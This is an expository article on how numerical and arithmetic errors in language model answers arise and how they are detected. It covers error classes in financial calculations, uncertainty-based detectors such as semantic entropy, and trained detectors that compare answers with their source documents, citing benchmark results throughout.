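# Catching Numerical and Arithmetic Errors in Language Model Outputs

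## What goes wrong with numbers in model answers

Large language models write text by predicting one fragment after another. People use them to read company accounts, summarise statistics and extract results from scientific papers, and some of the many figures in their answers are wrong in ways that are hard to see. A model may add incorrectly, take the value for the wrong year, drop a minus sign or confuse a ratio with a percentage. Methods for catching these errors come from statistics, machine learning, accounting and formal logic, and researchers disagree about which to trust most.

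All of these methods work on numeric claims, which are statements in a model's output that assert a specific quantity with its unit, period and subject. An example is "Apple's operating expenses rose 8.2% in fiscal 2025." Changing the year, or replacing operating expenses with research expenses, makes the claim false, but the sentence reads just as well.

### One table and seven wrong answers

The Apple figure makes a good running example because the sums are short and anyone can look them up. Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, a system that checks financial claims against company filings, use Apple's income statement to show what a test question looks like. They black out the total for operating expenses in 2025 and ask for it. The lines that matter, in millions of dollars, are these:

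| Fiscal year | Research and development | Selling and administration | Total operating expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 34,550 | 27,601 | 62,151 |
| 2024 | 31,370 | 26,097 | 57,467 |
| 2023 | 29,915 | 24,932 | 54,847 |

Adding 34,550 and 27,601 gives 62,151, the total operating expenses for fiscal 2025 in the annual report that Apple (2025) filed with the US securities regulator. Calculating the percentage change from the previous year is slightly harder. The increase is 62,151 − 57,467 = 4,684, and dividing it by the previous year's total gives 4,684 ÷ 57,467 = 0.0815, or 8.2% to one decimal place. The numbers that go into a calculation, here 62,151 and 57,467, are its operands.

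A model can miss 8.2% in many ways, and most of the misses look respectable.

| Answer | How a model could reach it | Class of error |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 4,684 ÷ 62,151, the right rise over the wrong year | Computation error (wrong operation) |
| 4.8% | 2,620 ÷ 54,847, the change from 2023 to 2024 | Selection error (wrong period) |
| 10.1% | 3,180 ÷ 31,370, research and development alone | Selection error (wrong line) |
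| −8.2% | Subtracting the new figure from the old one | Sign error |
| 0.082% | The ratio 0.082 with a percent sign after it | Scale error |
| 8.4% | A slip in the subtraction or the division | Computation error (near miss) |
| 11.3% | Nothing; the model made it up | Figure with no source |

The four named classes follow *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026), a study of wrong answers to questions about company filings. Wang sorts errors mechanically, by comparing the model's answer and written working with a reference calculation. A sign error has the right magnitude but the wrong sign. A scale error is off by a power of ten. In a selection error, the working omits at least one operand from the reference calculation, usually because the model took a figure from the wrong year or line. In a computation error, the working includes every operand, but the result is wrong because of an arithmetic slip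 or a wrong operation.

Wang often can't identify the class of error from the number alone, so needs to see the working. Apple's income before tax rose from 123,485 to 132,729 million dollars in the same year, which is also 7.5%. An answer of "7.5%" could therefore come from dividing by the wrong year or from reading the wrong line of the statement, and the two mistakes need different fixes.

All of these classes of error occur in practice. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test built on US company filings, describes a model that recalled two revenue shares correctly, 70% and 65%, but assigned each to the wrong year, which turned a fall into a rise. *FinChain* (2025), a set of financial problems with step-by-step solutions, records a sign error by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which calculated new minus old where the reference definition was old minus new. A model can also misread a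 sign because accountants print negative amounts in brackets. Apple's statement shows other income for 2025 as (321). A model that overlooks the brackets will add 321 to operating income instead of subtracting it, and report 133,371 million dollars before tax instead of 132,729 million.

Near misses are common when the source is hard to read. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), where AI agents answer questions from an archive of scanned financial records, more than a quarter of the wrong numbers differ from the right one in a single digit. Usually the cause is a misread digit, most often an 8 confused with a 6 or a 9. A misread digit fits Wang's scheme only loosely, since the agent found the right line and year, but like a selection error, it starts the calculation from a wrong operand.

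In about half of the failures of Grok (xAI) on the same benchmark, the figures in the reply appeared in nothing the agent had read. One reply was simply 1234.56. Training can cause a model to invent figures like these. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) further trained a small open model on financial text and then asked it for summaries. When passages contained no absolute amounts, the original model invented one for 0.8% of them, and the retrained versions did so for 90% or more. Stock phrases such as "USD 3.3 billion" recurred in summaries of unrelated documents.

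How far off a number must be to count as wrong is partly a matter of convention. Wang's grader accepts anything within 2% of the reference answer, so 8.3% would pass as the change in Apple's expenses and 8.4% would fail. Hall and colleagues allow half a unit in the last reported place, which is 0.05 percentage points for a percentage with one decimal, so 8.3% would fail too. Wang's grader also accepts answers that are off by a factor of 100 or 1,000, because models and answer keys often differ on whether to write 0.082 or 8.2%. That is sensible for grading, but it means 0.082% would pass. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025), a proposal for verifying figures in model answers, gives the example of a model putting Philippine economic growth in 2024 at 6% when the official figure was 5.7%, which rounds to 6%. Whether that counts as an error depends on the precision the reader was entitled to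 expect. Error rates from studies with different tolerances are not directly comparable.

### Three questions to put to a figure

Someone checking a calculated figure can check the arithmetic, the operands and the formula separately, since any one of them can be wrong when the others are right. A calculator will confirm that 4,684 divided by 62,151 is 7.5%, and both operands are correct, but the formula is wrong. The 4.8% figure comes from correct arithmetic and the right formula, but its operands are from the year before. The −8.2% and 0.082% figures also have formula errors, because the first subtracts in the wrong order and the second misplaces the percent sign in the final conversion. The 11.3% figure is invented, so there is no calculation to check.

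*FinanceReasoning* (2025), a benchmark of financial calculations, arrived at nearly the same division by reading through failed answers. Its categories include errors in applying the formula, extracting the numbers and calculating, with an additional category for misunderstanding the problem.

Choosing the formula is the tricky part, because it depends on how terms are defined. Apple's "operating expenses" exclude the cost of the goods and services it sells. A reader who includes that cost will compare $283,111 million with $267,819 million and calculate a 5.7% rise. The figures and arithmetic are correct, so a checker needs to know Apple's definition to rule that answer out.

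Numerical errors in model answers often come from wrong formulas or misread inputs, and which to check for first depends on the material. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026), which tested models on questions about credit card agreements, found that the most common failure was identifying the right concept but applying the wrong formula or contract rule. Calculation errors made up 14%, and several of those were date errors, such as miscounting the days between two dates. In *FinanceReasoning*, formula errors increase as problems get harder, while extraction errors stay rare. In *TreasuryQA Bench*, which uses blurry scans, misread digits caused 36% of failed attempts. A calculator alone would not have fixed most of the errors in any of these three quite different settings.

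### Why a fluent sentence hides all three

The answer "Apple's operating expenses rose 7.5% in fiscal 2025" gives a result and a label taken from the question, but no operands or formula, so a reader has no calculation to redo. Hall and colleagues point out that such a figure may be hard to detect or trace once it enters a spreadsheet or valuation model.

Checking an answer against the source can miss these errors. Apple's report prints rounded percentage changes next to its expense lines, including 8% for the total in 2025, 5% for the total a year earlier and 10% for research and development. A reader checking a wrong answer of 4.8% or 10.1% for the 2025 total could find 5% or 10% in the same table and take it as confirmation. Even the correct entry doesn't help a reader choose between 7.5% and 8.4%, since both round to 8%.

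An exact-looking figure can also be more persuasive than it should be. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed language models a workplace conversation in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. Sometimes one source backed its estimate with statistics that could not be true, such as a margin of error far too narrow for a sample of 2,400. The impossible statistics increased that source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did. Inability to spot the error does not explain this, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 identified the too-narrow margin every time when it was shown the same claim alone and told to review it. In the conversation, its reasoning questioned the figure in only about 15% of cases. The six models in the study are no longer the newest, and later ones may do better.

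People also have trouble catching AI errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to judge facts that an AI system had extracted from science articles, with 30% of the facts deliberately wrong. Participants who had the article accepted 71.5% of the facts, while those who instead had an AI-written explanation accepted 86.5%. Combined with the accuracy scores, these averages imply that the first group accepted about 8 of every 30 wrong facts and the second about 18. Many of the facts were places or recommendations, not numbers, and the participants had little at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to an accounts department. But in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), a survey of business professionals who reviewed AI-written data analyses, participants struggled to spot serious flaws even though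 the researchers had warned them that the AI often erred and paid them to find mistakes.

Checking an answer with a second AI system does not reliably catch errors, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *TreasuryQA Bench*, when an agent gave a wrong number, another agent had given the same wrong number in 62% of cases.

### How to score a check

If neither readers nor models notice these errors unaided, the task falls to some deliberate check, and comparing checks requires a few measures.

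*To Err Is Human* (2025) reports on an AI checker that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. The checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, was 263 ÷ 316, or 83%. Recall is the share of real mistakes that a checker finds. Nobody knows how many mistakes a published paper contains, so the researchers planted 90. The checker caught 54 of them, a recall of 60%.

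It is easy to raise a checker's recall at the expense of its precision, or the reverse. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested language models on 105 sets of company accounts, 62 with a planted error and 43 clean. A checker that flagged all 105 would have perfect recall (62 of 62) but only 59% precision (62 of 105). Nine of the fourteen complete runs came close to this, raising false alarms on at least 95% of the clean accounts.

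Many detectors give each answer a suspicion score and let the user choose the cutoff. Researchers rate these detectors by AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher score than a random right one. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong answer scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A high AUROC means the ranking is good, but it is not enough to predict how many false alarms a user will see, because that also depends on how rare wrong answers are and which cutoff the user chooses.

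In finance, the decision is often whether to let a figure through, and the serious mistake is then a false accept, where a check approves a wrong claim. Hall and colleagues had a language model judge 67 answers to questions about filings. It approved 54, but 23 of those were false accepts, so its precision was 31 ÷ 54, or 57%. Precision here means the share of approved answers that are right, whereas for the paper checker it meant the share of flags that are right.

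A check may also abstain, which means it neither accepts nor rejects a figure because it cannot establish support for it. On the same 67 answers, VeriFin abstained 15 times, so its coverage, the share of cases it decided, was 52 ÷ 67, or 78%. A count of false accepts means little without the coverage, because a check that abstained on every answer would have no false accepts.

### Six views on what to trust

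Researchers have argued for six ways of catching numerical errors. They differ mainly in what they rely on to determine whether a figure is right.

- For some, the authority is the model's own uncertainty: if it gives different figures when asked again, or assigns its answer a low probability, the answer is suspect.
- Others train a separate detector on examples of supported and unsupported statements, and rely on its comparison of the answer with the source text.
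- A third group reads the model's internal activations, the numbers inside the network as it works, on the theory that they carry signs of error which the written answer does not.
- The simplest proposal is to ask a language model to check the figure, and to take its judgement as the verdict.
- Advocates of recomputation run a program on the source values and trust the result of the calculation over any model's opinion of it.
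- The strictest approach accepts a figure only if it follows from officially filed data by a formula fixed independently of the answer.

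## The case for trusting the model's own uncertainty

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a few digits) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one, usually with some randomness. If the model's training or the preceding text determines a number, almost all the probability falls on that number, and the model gives it each time it is run. Otherwise, the probability spreads over several plausible numbers, and repeated runs produce different ones. Two conflicting numbers can't both be right, so disagreement between runs reveals an error without anyone checking a source document.

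Using the model's own uncertainty to catch errors is attractive because it requires no answer key, labelled collection of past mistakes or knowledge of accounting. An invented growth rate of 11.3% should be easy to catch, since nothing makes 11.3% more likely than 10.9% or 13%.

### Doubt within a single answer

The signal that takes the least extra computation comes from the probabilities the model produces as it writes its answer. Software can record the probability of each token the model wrote and average the logarithms. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of error detectors, includes this average log-probability as one of its methods and treats a low value as a sign of error.

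Averaging log-probabilities across tokens works poorly for figures because it can hide doubt about a single digit. Suppose a model writes "12.4%" as four tokens, with a probability of 0.5 on the final digit and 0.99 on each of the other three. The average log-probability is −0.18, equivalent to a typical token probability of 0.83. In a twenty-token sentence whose other tokens all have a probability of 0.99, the typical probability rises to 0.96, even though the digit is just as doubtful. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), a study of confident errors on trivia questions, instead looks only at the first token of the answer. That can be worse for figures, because 12.4% and 12.6% may well start with the same token.

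P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids the dilution by scoring the answer as a whole. A second prompt gives the model the question and its own answer, with two options, A for true and B for false. The score is the probability the model assigns to "A". This requires one more short query, and the model judging the answer is the same one that made the mistake.

### Asking the same question again

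The other methods compare more than one answer. In self-consistency, the user samples several worked solutions and takes the most common final figure. The technique was designed to improve answers, but the share of samples that agree also serves as a measure of confidence.

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) checks each sentence of a finished text against fresh samples from the same model. In one version, a language model judges whether each sample supports the sentence, and a sentence that few samples support is suspect. The method needs only the text of the answers, so it works on models whose owners don't release token probabilities.

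Semantic entropy measures how widely the samples spread over different meanings. The word "meanings" matters because "12.4%" and "an increase of 12.4 per cent" are different strings but the same answer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues, who published the best-known version in 2024, used ten.
2. Compare the answers in pairs with an entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text follows from, contradicts or is neutral to another. Two answers belong to the same group if each follows from the other.
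3. Divide the number of answers in each group by the total, which gives each group a share *p*.
4. Calculate the entropy, H = −Σ *p* ln *p*, adding up over the groups.

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It is zero when all the answers fall into one group. With ten samples, its maximum is ln 10, or about 2.30, when all ten answers differ.

Suppose a model is asked how fast a company's revenue grew, and six of ten samples give 12.4%, three give 12.6% and one gives −12.4%. If the entailment model treats 12.4% and 12.6% as different answers, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. If it merges them, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy drops to 0.33.

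| Ten sampled answers | Groups | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Six 12.4%, three 12.6%, one −12.4% | Three | 0.90 |
| The same answers, with 12.4% and 12.6% merged | Two | 0.33 |
| One wrong figure, ten times | One | 0 |

### How entailment models group numbers

Whether entailment models merge nearby numbers matters for checking figures, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Some of it comes from *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which lists the sampled answers to several questions and shows how they were grouped. Asked when McDonald's sold a million burgers, a small Llama model from Meta answered 1955 twice and 1954 once, and the entailment model put all three answers in one group. The other seven samples were mostly refusals and evasions. The reported entropy is 1.42, and separating 1954 from 1955 would have raised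 it to 1.61.

Entailment models also make the opposite mistake of separating answers that match. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) found in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* that the entailment model in Farquhar and colleagues' code occasionally put identical strings into different groups, and they had to correct for it.

For figures, an alternative is to extract the number from each answer and compare the numbers directly. This requires a tolerance, and the choice of tolerance affects the entropy. The values 12.4% and 12.6% differ by about 1.6% of their value, so the 2% tolerance in Wang's grader would merge them, while Hall and colleagues' tolerance of half a unit in the last place would not. The same ten answers have an entropy of 0.33 under Wang's tolerance and 0.90 under Hall and colleagues'.

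Another of Ji and colleagues' examples shows a failure that better grouping wouldn't fix. The model was asked which substance chemists were trying to synthesise when they discovered the dye mauveine. Its main answer, sampled with little randomness, was quinoline, which is wrong. All ten of the more random samples gave the right answer, quinine, so the semantic entropy was zero, which wrongly suggested that the main answer was reliable. Semantic entropy compares the samples only with each other, so it couldn't detect that they all contradicted the main answer. Checking the main answer against the samples, as SelfCheckGPT does, would have caught the error.

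### Good results on word problems

Semantic entropy does well on simple arithmetic. Ciosek and colleagues tested it on SVAMP, a set of short word problems that state all the numbers in the question, and compared several scores on three open models. The table gives the AUROC of four of these scores, with five samples per problem for the two entropy methods.

| Model | Log-probability | P(True) | Semantic entropy, from counts | Semantic entropy, Bayesian |
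|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The Bayesian method worked best on arithmetic, scoring only 0.69 to 0.79 on the same study's three sets of general-knowledge and reading questions. One likely reason is that arithmetic errors are fairly random, so they differ each time the model answers. P(True) worked on the largest model but did worse than guessing on the two smaller ones, which tended to assign a higher probability of truth to their wrong answers than to their right ones.

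The method in the Bayesian column corrects a weakness of counting, which gives an entropy of zero whether two samples agree or ten, although ten are much better evidence. Ciosek and colleagues start from a prior belief about how the probability might divide among the possible meanings, update it with each sample, and report the average entropy under the updated belief. In the simplest case, with two possible meanings and every division equally likely at the outset, two agreeing samples give an expected entropy of 0.46 nats and ten give 0.25. Their full method also uses the probability of each sampled answer, so it can work from a single sample. On SVAMP, it reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.84 with one sample, where counting can't do better than 0.5 because the counted entropy of one sample is always zero.

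These results are a fair test of whether inconsistency in a model's answers reveals bad arithmetic. They are a weaker guide to financial filings, where a model must first find the right line and year among hundreds of figures and may make the same mistake each time.

### Wrong answers that never vary

Another question from Ji and colleagues was "What is a third divided by a half?" The answer is two thirds, but the model treated "a third" as 3, divided it by 0.5 and got 6. The semantic entropy over ten samples was zero, which indicates no uncertainty.

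The ten samples vary more than the entropy of zero suggests. Six give 6 as the answer. The other four hit the length limit before giving any result, and two of those had already correctly written that a third is 1/3. The entailment model still put all ten in one group. Even putting the four unfinished answers in a single separate group would have given an entropy of 0.67. The zero is therefore partly due to how the entailment model grouped the samples, though most of them did repeat the same mistake.

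Tan and colleagues call a wrong answer that a model repeats in this way a self-consistent error. Their definition starts from the model's greedy answer, the one it gives when the software always picks the most probable token. The error is self-consistent if that answer is wrong and 15 further samples, drawn with moderate randomness, all mean the same thing. If any of the 15 differs, the error is inconsistent. To see how detectors cope with each kind, they built two test sets for each model with equal numbers of errors, one set containing only self-consistent errors and the other only inconsistent ones, and added the same number of right answers to each. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, on science questions:

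| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on the model's own activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy goes from the best of the three uncertainty measures to slightly worse than guessing. Much of that drop follows from its definition. When all the samples agree on a wrong answer, the entropy is zero, the lowest possible score. A right answer can tie with that but can't beat it, and a tie counts as half, so the AUROC can't be much above 0.5. Across four models and two sets of questions, the scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, roughly as expected. The drops for log-probability and P(True) are more informative because their definitions don't force them. Neither measure depends on sampling, yet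 both lost much of their ability to detect these errors.

Tan and colleagues found that as Qwen models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. The larger models therefore made fewer mistakes, but a greater share of the remaining ones were errors that sampling can't find. This weakens the case for trusting the model's own uncertainty. The models date from 2024 and the questions were science and trivia, so the trend may not hold for newer models or for numerical answers. The threshold for calling an error self-consistent is also somewhat loose, since more randomness in the sampling would probably break up some of the unanimous answers.

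Uncertainty measures are based on the intuition that a model tends to go wrong when it lacks the knowledge to answer, and that this lack makes it less certain. Simhi and colleagues showed that a model can be confidently wrong about something it gets right in other circumstances. They chose trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then added a short preamble, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and collected the questions the model now got wrong. For each measure of certainty, they set the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain.

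Moving the cutoff doesn't solve the problem, because many right answers had low certainty too. Instruction training, which almost every commercial chatbot goes through, made the problem worse. About a fifth of the wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of one Mistral model, and at least 0.9 in the instruction-trained version.

The confident errors also recurred more often than chance would predict. Simhi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different preamble, a dialogue between two students, and measured how much the two sets of confident errors overlapped. For Llama on one set of trivia questions, with confidence measured by token probability, the overlap was 27%, compared with under 4% for randomly chosen errors.

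Longer answers add another difficulty because later statements build on earlier ones. If a model invents a revenue figure and then calculates a profit margin from it, it may show little uncertainty about the margin. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested semantic entropy on individual claims in four small Qwen models' answers to open-ended factual questions. For each claim, an entailment model judged whether each of 25 other answers to the same prompt supported it, contradicted it or did neither, and the score was the entropy over those three verdicts. Scores were 28% to 34% lower for fabrications that directly followed another fabrication than for the first one in an answer. For the largest model, the average fell from 0.255 to 0.167 nats. The follow-on fabrications were also nearly four times as numerous as the first ones.

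Chakrabarti attributes the drop to the way a model conditions on its own text. Once the model has written a false statement, its uncertainty falls back within a token or so, although its predictions stay further than before from those of a stronger model. The drop could also occur because the other answers don't mention the detail in a claim. If none of the 25 does, all the verdicts are neutral and the entropy is zero, however doubtful the claim. Other answers are likely to leave out a follow-on detail about an invented fact. The test compared fabrications only with each other, not with true claims, so it doesn't give a rate of missed errors. It also used general prose rather than calculations.

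### Borrowing a second model's doubts

Tan and colleagues propose a remedy that relies on different models making different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. A second model might therefore detect an error when the first one doesn't.

The method uses probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether an answer is wrong. One probe uses the activations of the model that wrote the answer. The other uses those of a second model, the verifier, as it processes the question and answer. The final score is (1 − λ) × the first probe's score + λ × the second's, where λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the researchers choose on separate validation data. The verifier processes the answer only once, which takes much less computation than generating ten new answers.

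Adding the verifier raised the AUROC on Llama's self-consistent errors in the science questions from 0.79 to 0.87. When the probe was trained on trivia questions and tested on science, the verifier raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.83. Larger verifiers helped more, and between two small verifiers of the same size, the one from a different model family did better.

When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the answers, the best weight on the verifier (λ) was 0.85 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama and 1.00 with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen. A weight of 1.00 ignores the first model's activations completely, so the check relies on the bigger model's judgement instead of the first model's own uncertainty.

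It is also unclear whether the low overlap between models' errors carries over to numbers. The agents in TreasuryQA Bench often gave the same wrong numbers. That comparison is looser than Tan and colleagues' because a match with any other agent counted, and an agent didn't have to repeat its error. Still, models reading the same blurred digit or ambiguous table have a common reason to go wrong, which they lack when recalling trivia.

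### What defenders can still claim

Defenders of uncertainty measures argue that these signals are useful even if they miss some errors, because they take little compute, need no source to check against, and still rank the answers on which a model is uncertain. Log-probability takes no extra compute. Semantic entropy takes more, because ten samples mean ten more generations and up to 45 pairs of answers to compare. But Ciosek and colleagues matched the usual quality with 59% of the samples on average, partly by drawing more for hard questions and fewer for easy ones.

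An AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors is also high enough to rank answers sensibly for human review, and for a figure with no accessible source there may be little other evidence. This supports treating disagreement as a reason to distrust a figure, but not treating agreement as a reason to approve one, which is what someone filling in a valuation model would most like to do.

Asking a question in different wordings may catch some confident errors. In Simhi and colleagues' experiment, the model had answered the plain form of every question correctly, so comparing its answers across wordings would have exposed the conflict. This works only if some wording produces the right answer. A model that always divides the rise in Apple's operating expenses by the 2025 total will give the same wrong answer, 7.5%, to every wording.

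## The case for trained detectors that compare text with its source

A detector that compares an answer with its source may catch an error that the model repeats every time. For example, the model's figure of 7.5% for the rise in Apple's operating expenses conflicts with the income statement, whose figures give 8.2%. Developers use examples to train the detector to distinguish statements that a source supports from statements that it doesn't, then run it on each new answer. It needs only text, so in principle it works whichever model wrote the answer. It can also be small and fast.

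Most of these detectors look for every kind of hallucination, the term researchers use for content that the source doesn't support. Wrong figures are only one kind, so a detector that does well overall may not do well on numbers.

### How a source and an answer become a score

Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *FinReflectKG*, compared six methods on company filings. Five of them cover the main designs:

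- An entailment model, the type of classifier that semantic entropy uses to group answers, here compares the source with the question and answer. The user sets a cutoff on the probability it gives to entailment or to contradiction.
- An embedding model turns text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the answer's vector and that of each line of the source, usually taking the closest line.
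- A fine-tuned classifier takes the source, question and answer together and returns a single number between 0 and 1 for how consistent they are.
- A span detector marks the stretches of the answer that look unsupported and gives each a confidence, which the user combines into a score for the whole answer.
- A trained judge is a language model with further training on labelled examples, which outputs "pass" or "fail".

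The sixth is a prompted judge, a general model with no training for the task, which rates the answer from 1 to 5.

Changing one digit may barely move some of these scores. The effect is easiest to see in a cruder measure from *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026), the share of an answer's three-word sequences that also appear in the source. A 50-word answer has 48 such sequences, and a number in the middle belongs to three of them, so replacing a correct figure with a wrong one lowers the score by at most 3 ÷ 48, or about 6 percentage points. If the figure is calculated, the score may not change at all. Apple's report gives the rise in operating expenses as 8%, so no sequence containing "8.2%" or "7.5%" matches it.

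Embeddings capture more than shared words, but they have a similar problem. The line for total operating expenses in Apple's statement contains 62,151, 57,467 and 54,847. An answer that gives any of these as the 2025 total matches the line's subject, so all three answers are likely to score well.

Entailment models face a different difficulty. Apple's statement doesn't give the growth rate to one decimal place, so a model has to do the division to know that 8.2% follows from it and 7.5% doesn't. Span detectors and judges can assess the figure separately from the words around it, but they still need the result of the division. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) addresses this by splitting answers into small claims and checking the numerical ones with a separate method.

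### Six methods on company filings

Kumar and colleagues' benchmark, HalluBench, has 755 questions and answers about the 2024 annual reports of 57 large US companies. A Qwen model wrote them, and nine AI researchers and engineers judged 513 of the answers supported and 242 unsupported. Each method ran twice, once with only the text of the page and once with that text plus five to seven facts a language model had extracted from it. Some of these facts were wrong. A typical fact links Procter & Gamble to guidance of 4% for fiscal 2024.

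The main score is F1, which here measures how well a method identifies supported answers. It combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR ÷ (P + R). The table also gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between a method's verdicts and the true labels. MCC is 1 for a perfect method and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the labels.

| Method | F1, text only | F1, with facts | MCC, text only | MCC, with facts |
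|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge (Qwen) | 0.863 | 0.818 | 0.505 | 0.205 |
| Fine-tuned classifier (Vectara) | 0.848 | 0.810 | 0.435 | 0.242 |
| Trained judge (Lynx) | 0.831 | 0.809 | 0.374 | 0.185 |
| Span detector (LettuceDetect) | 0.827 | 0.809 | 0.343 | 0.054 |
| Embedding similarity (Qwen) | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.317 | 0.288 |
| Entailment model (DeBERTa) | 0.809 | 0.808 | 0.177 | 0.117 |

An F1 of 0.82 to 0.86 is only slightly better than the score from approving every answer. That would give a precision of 513 ÷ 755, or 0.68, and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.81. The entailment model approved 98% of the answers and caught only 13 of the 242 unsupported ones. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because Kumar and colleagues chose each method's cutoff on the same 755 answers they used to test it.

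With the extracted facts added, every method's F1 was within 0.02 of the score it would get by approving everything. The MCC fell by 59% for the prompted judge and 84% for the span detector, but by 9% for embedding similarity. The most common cause of these failures was a fact attached to the wrong period. The prompted and trained judges' verdicts tended to agree with the extracted facts even when the text on the page contradicted them.

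Embedding similarity probably held up because it uses the closest line in the source, and a few extra lines seldom change which line that is. But a score that hardly changes when someone adds a wrong value to the evidence may also hardly change when the answer contains one, which would make it less useful for checking figures.

It is also unclear how many of HalluBench's errors are numerical. The instructions for writing questions ruled out computation, so the set has no sums, differences or growth rates. Annotators rejected answers that left out a unit given in the source or assumed one that wasn't there, and such mistakes can lead to scale errors. They also rejected answers with no basis in the text and answers whose supporting extracted fact contained a wrong value. An answer that agreed with the filing could therefore count as unsupported because the extracted fact was wrong, and a method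 working from the text alone could not know this. The embedding result is evidence about noisy sources, but it provides little evidence of whether the method can tell a right figure from a wrong one.

### Long documents and a giveaway

Ji, Seyler and colleagues (2025) built *PHANTOM*, a larger benchmark based on US company and fund filings, to test detectors on long documents. They started from passages of about 500 tokens and had a Llama model write a right and a wrong answer to each question. They then surrounded each passage with real filing text, up to 30,000 tokens in all, and placed the evidence at the beginning, middle or end. Detection got worse as the documents got longer. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on the same kind of data substantially improved its detection.

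Part of that improvement may come from the length of the answers rather than from comparing them with the source. Chen and colleagues compared 15,443 pairs of right and wrong answers from PHANTOM and found that the wrong ones averaged 76.5 words and the right ones 35.0. No wrong answer was shorter than 28 words, while half the right answers had 25 words or fewer. A rule that flagged every answer of 28 words or more would therefore catch all the wrong answers and pass at least half of the right ones, giving an accuracy of at least 75% without using the filing. A detector trained on these pairs could learn to rely on length, and would then miss a short wrong answer such as "7.5%".

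PHANTOM is also only partly about numbers. About 81% of its wrong answers misrepresent the source, but 29% contain no digits.

To see each kind of error more clearly, Chen and colleagues had a model write new wrong answers to 454 of the questions, and a separate check confirmed 400 of these as numerical errors. Across all kinds of error, the wrong answers had an average word-sequence overlap with the source of 0.271, close to the 0.321 for right answers. Yet a prompted judge missed only 6.8% of the numerical errors, compared with 38.2% of the reasoning errors. Some methods that read text can therefore catch a wrong number that similarity scores miss. However, the numerical errors were mostly small edits to otherwise correct answers, and a judge can catch many of those by finding the original figure in the filing.

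### Training on planted errors

If general detectors are weak on numbers, one remedy is to train them on numerical errors. Real errors with reliable labels are scarce, so developers usually insert mistakes into correct answers. Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, used this method to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to mark errors by type and suggest corrections, but they had no separate category for numerical errors.

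Tan, Huang and Wu (2025), in *FRED*, adapted the method to finance and added categories for numerical and temporal errors. They started with correct answers from FinQA and TAT-QA, two sets of questions that require calculations from financial tables and text. Three language models inserted errors into these answers and tagged each error with its type, the original words and the replacement. The researchers discarded badly formed examples, removed the tags so that the errors were unmarked, and trained models to restore the tags and the correct words. The largest training set had 36,000 examples.

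They compared the results with OpenAI's o3, which received instructions and an example but no training. These are the scores for numerical errors, out of 100:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, prompted | 37.2 | 87.1 | 52.2 |
| Phi-4 mini (4 billion parameters), 36,000 examples | 46.6 | 56.7 | 51.1 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion), 8,000 examples | 92.1 | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion), 36,000 examples | 94.2 | 79.0 | 86.0 |

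Training clearly helped, and so did more examples, but most of the trained model's advantage over o3 is in precision. o3 found 87% of the planted numerical errors and the best trained model found 79%, so the trained model would miss more wrong figures. Numerical errors were also its weakest category.

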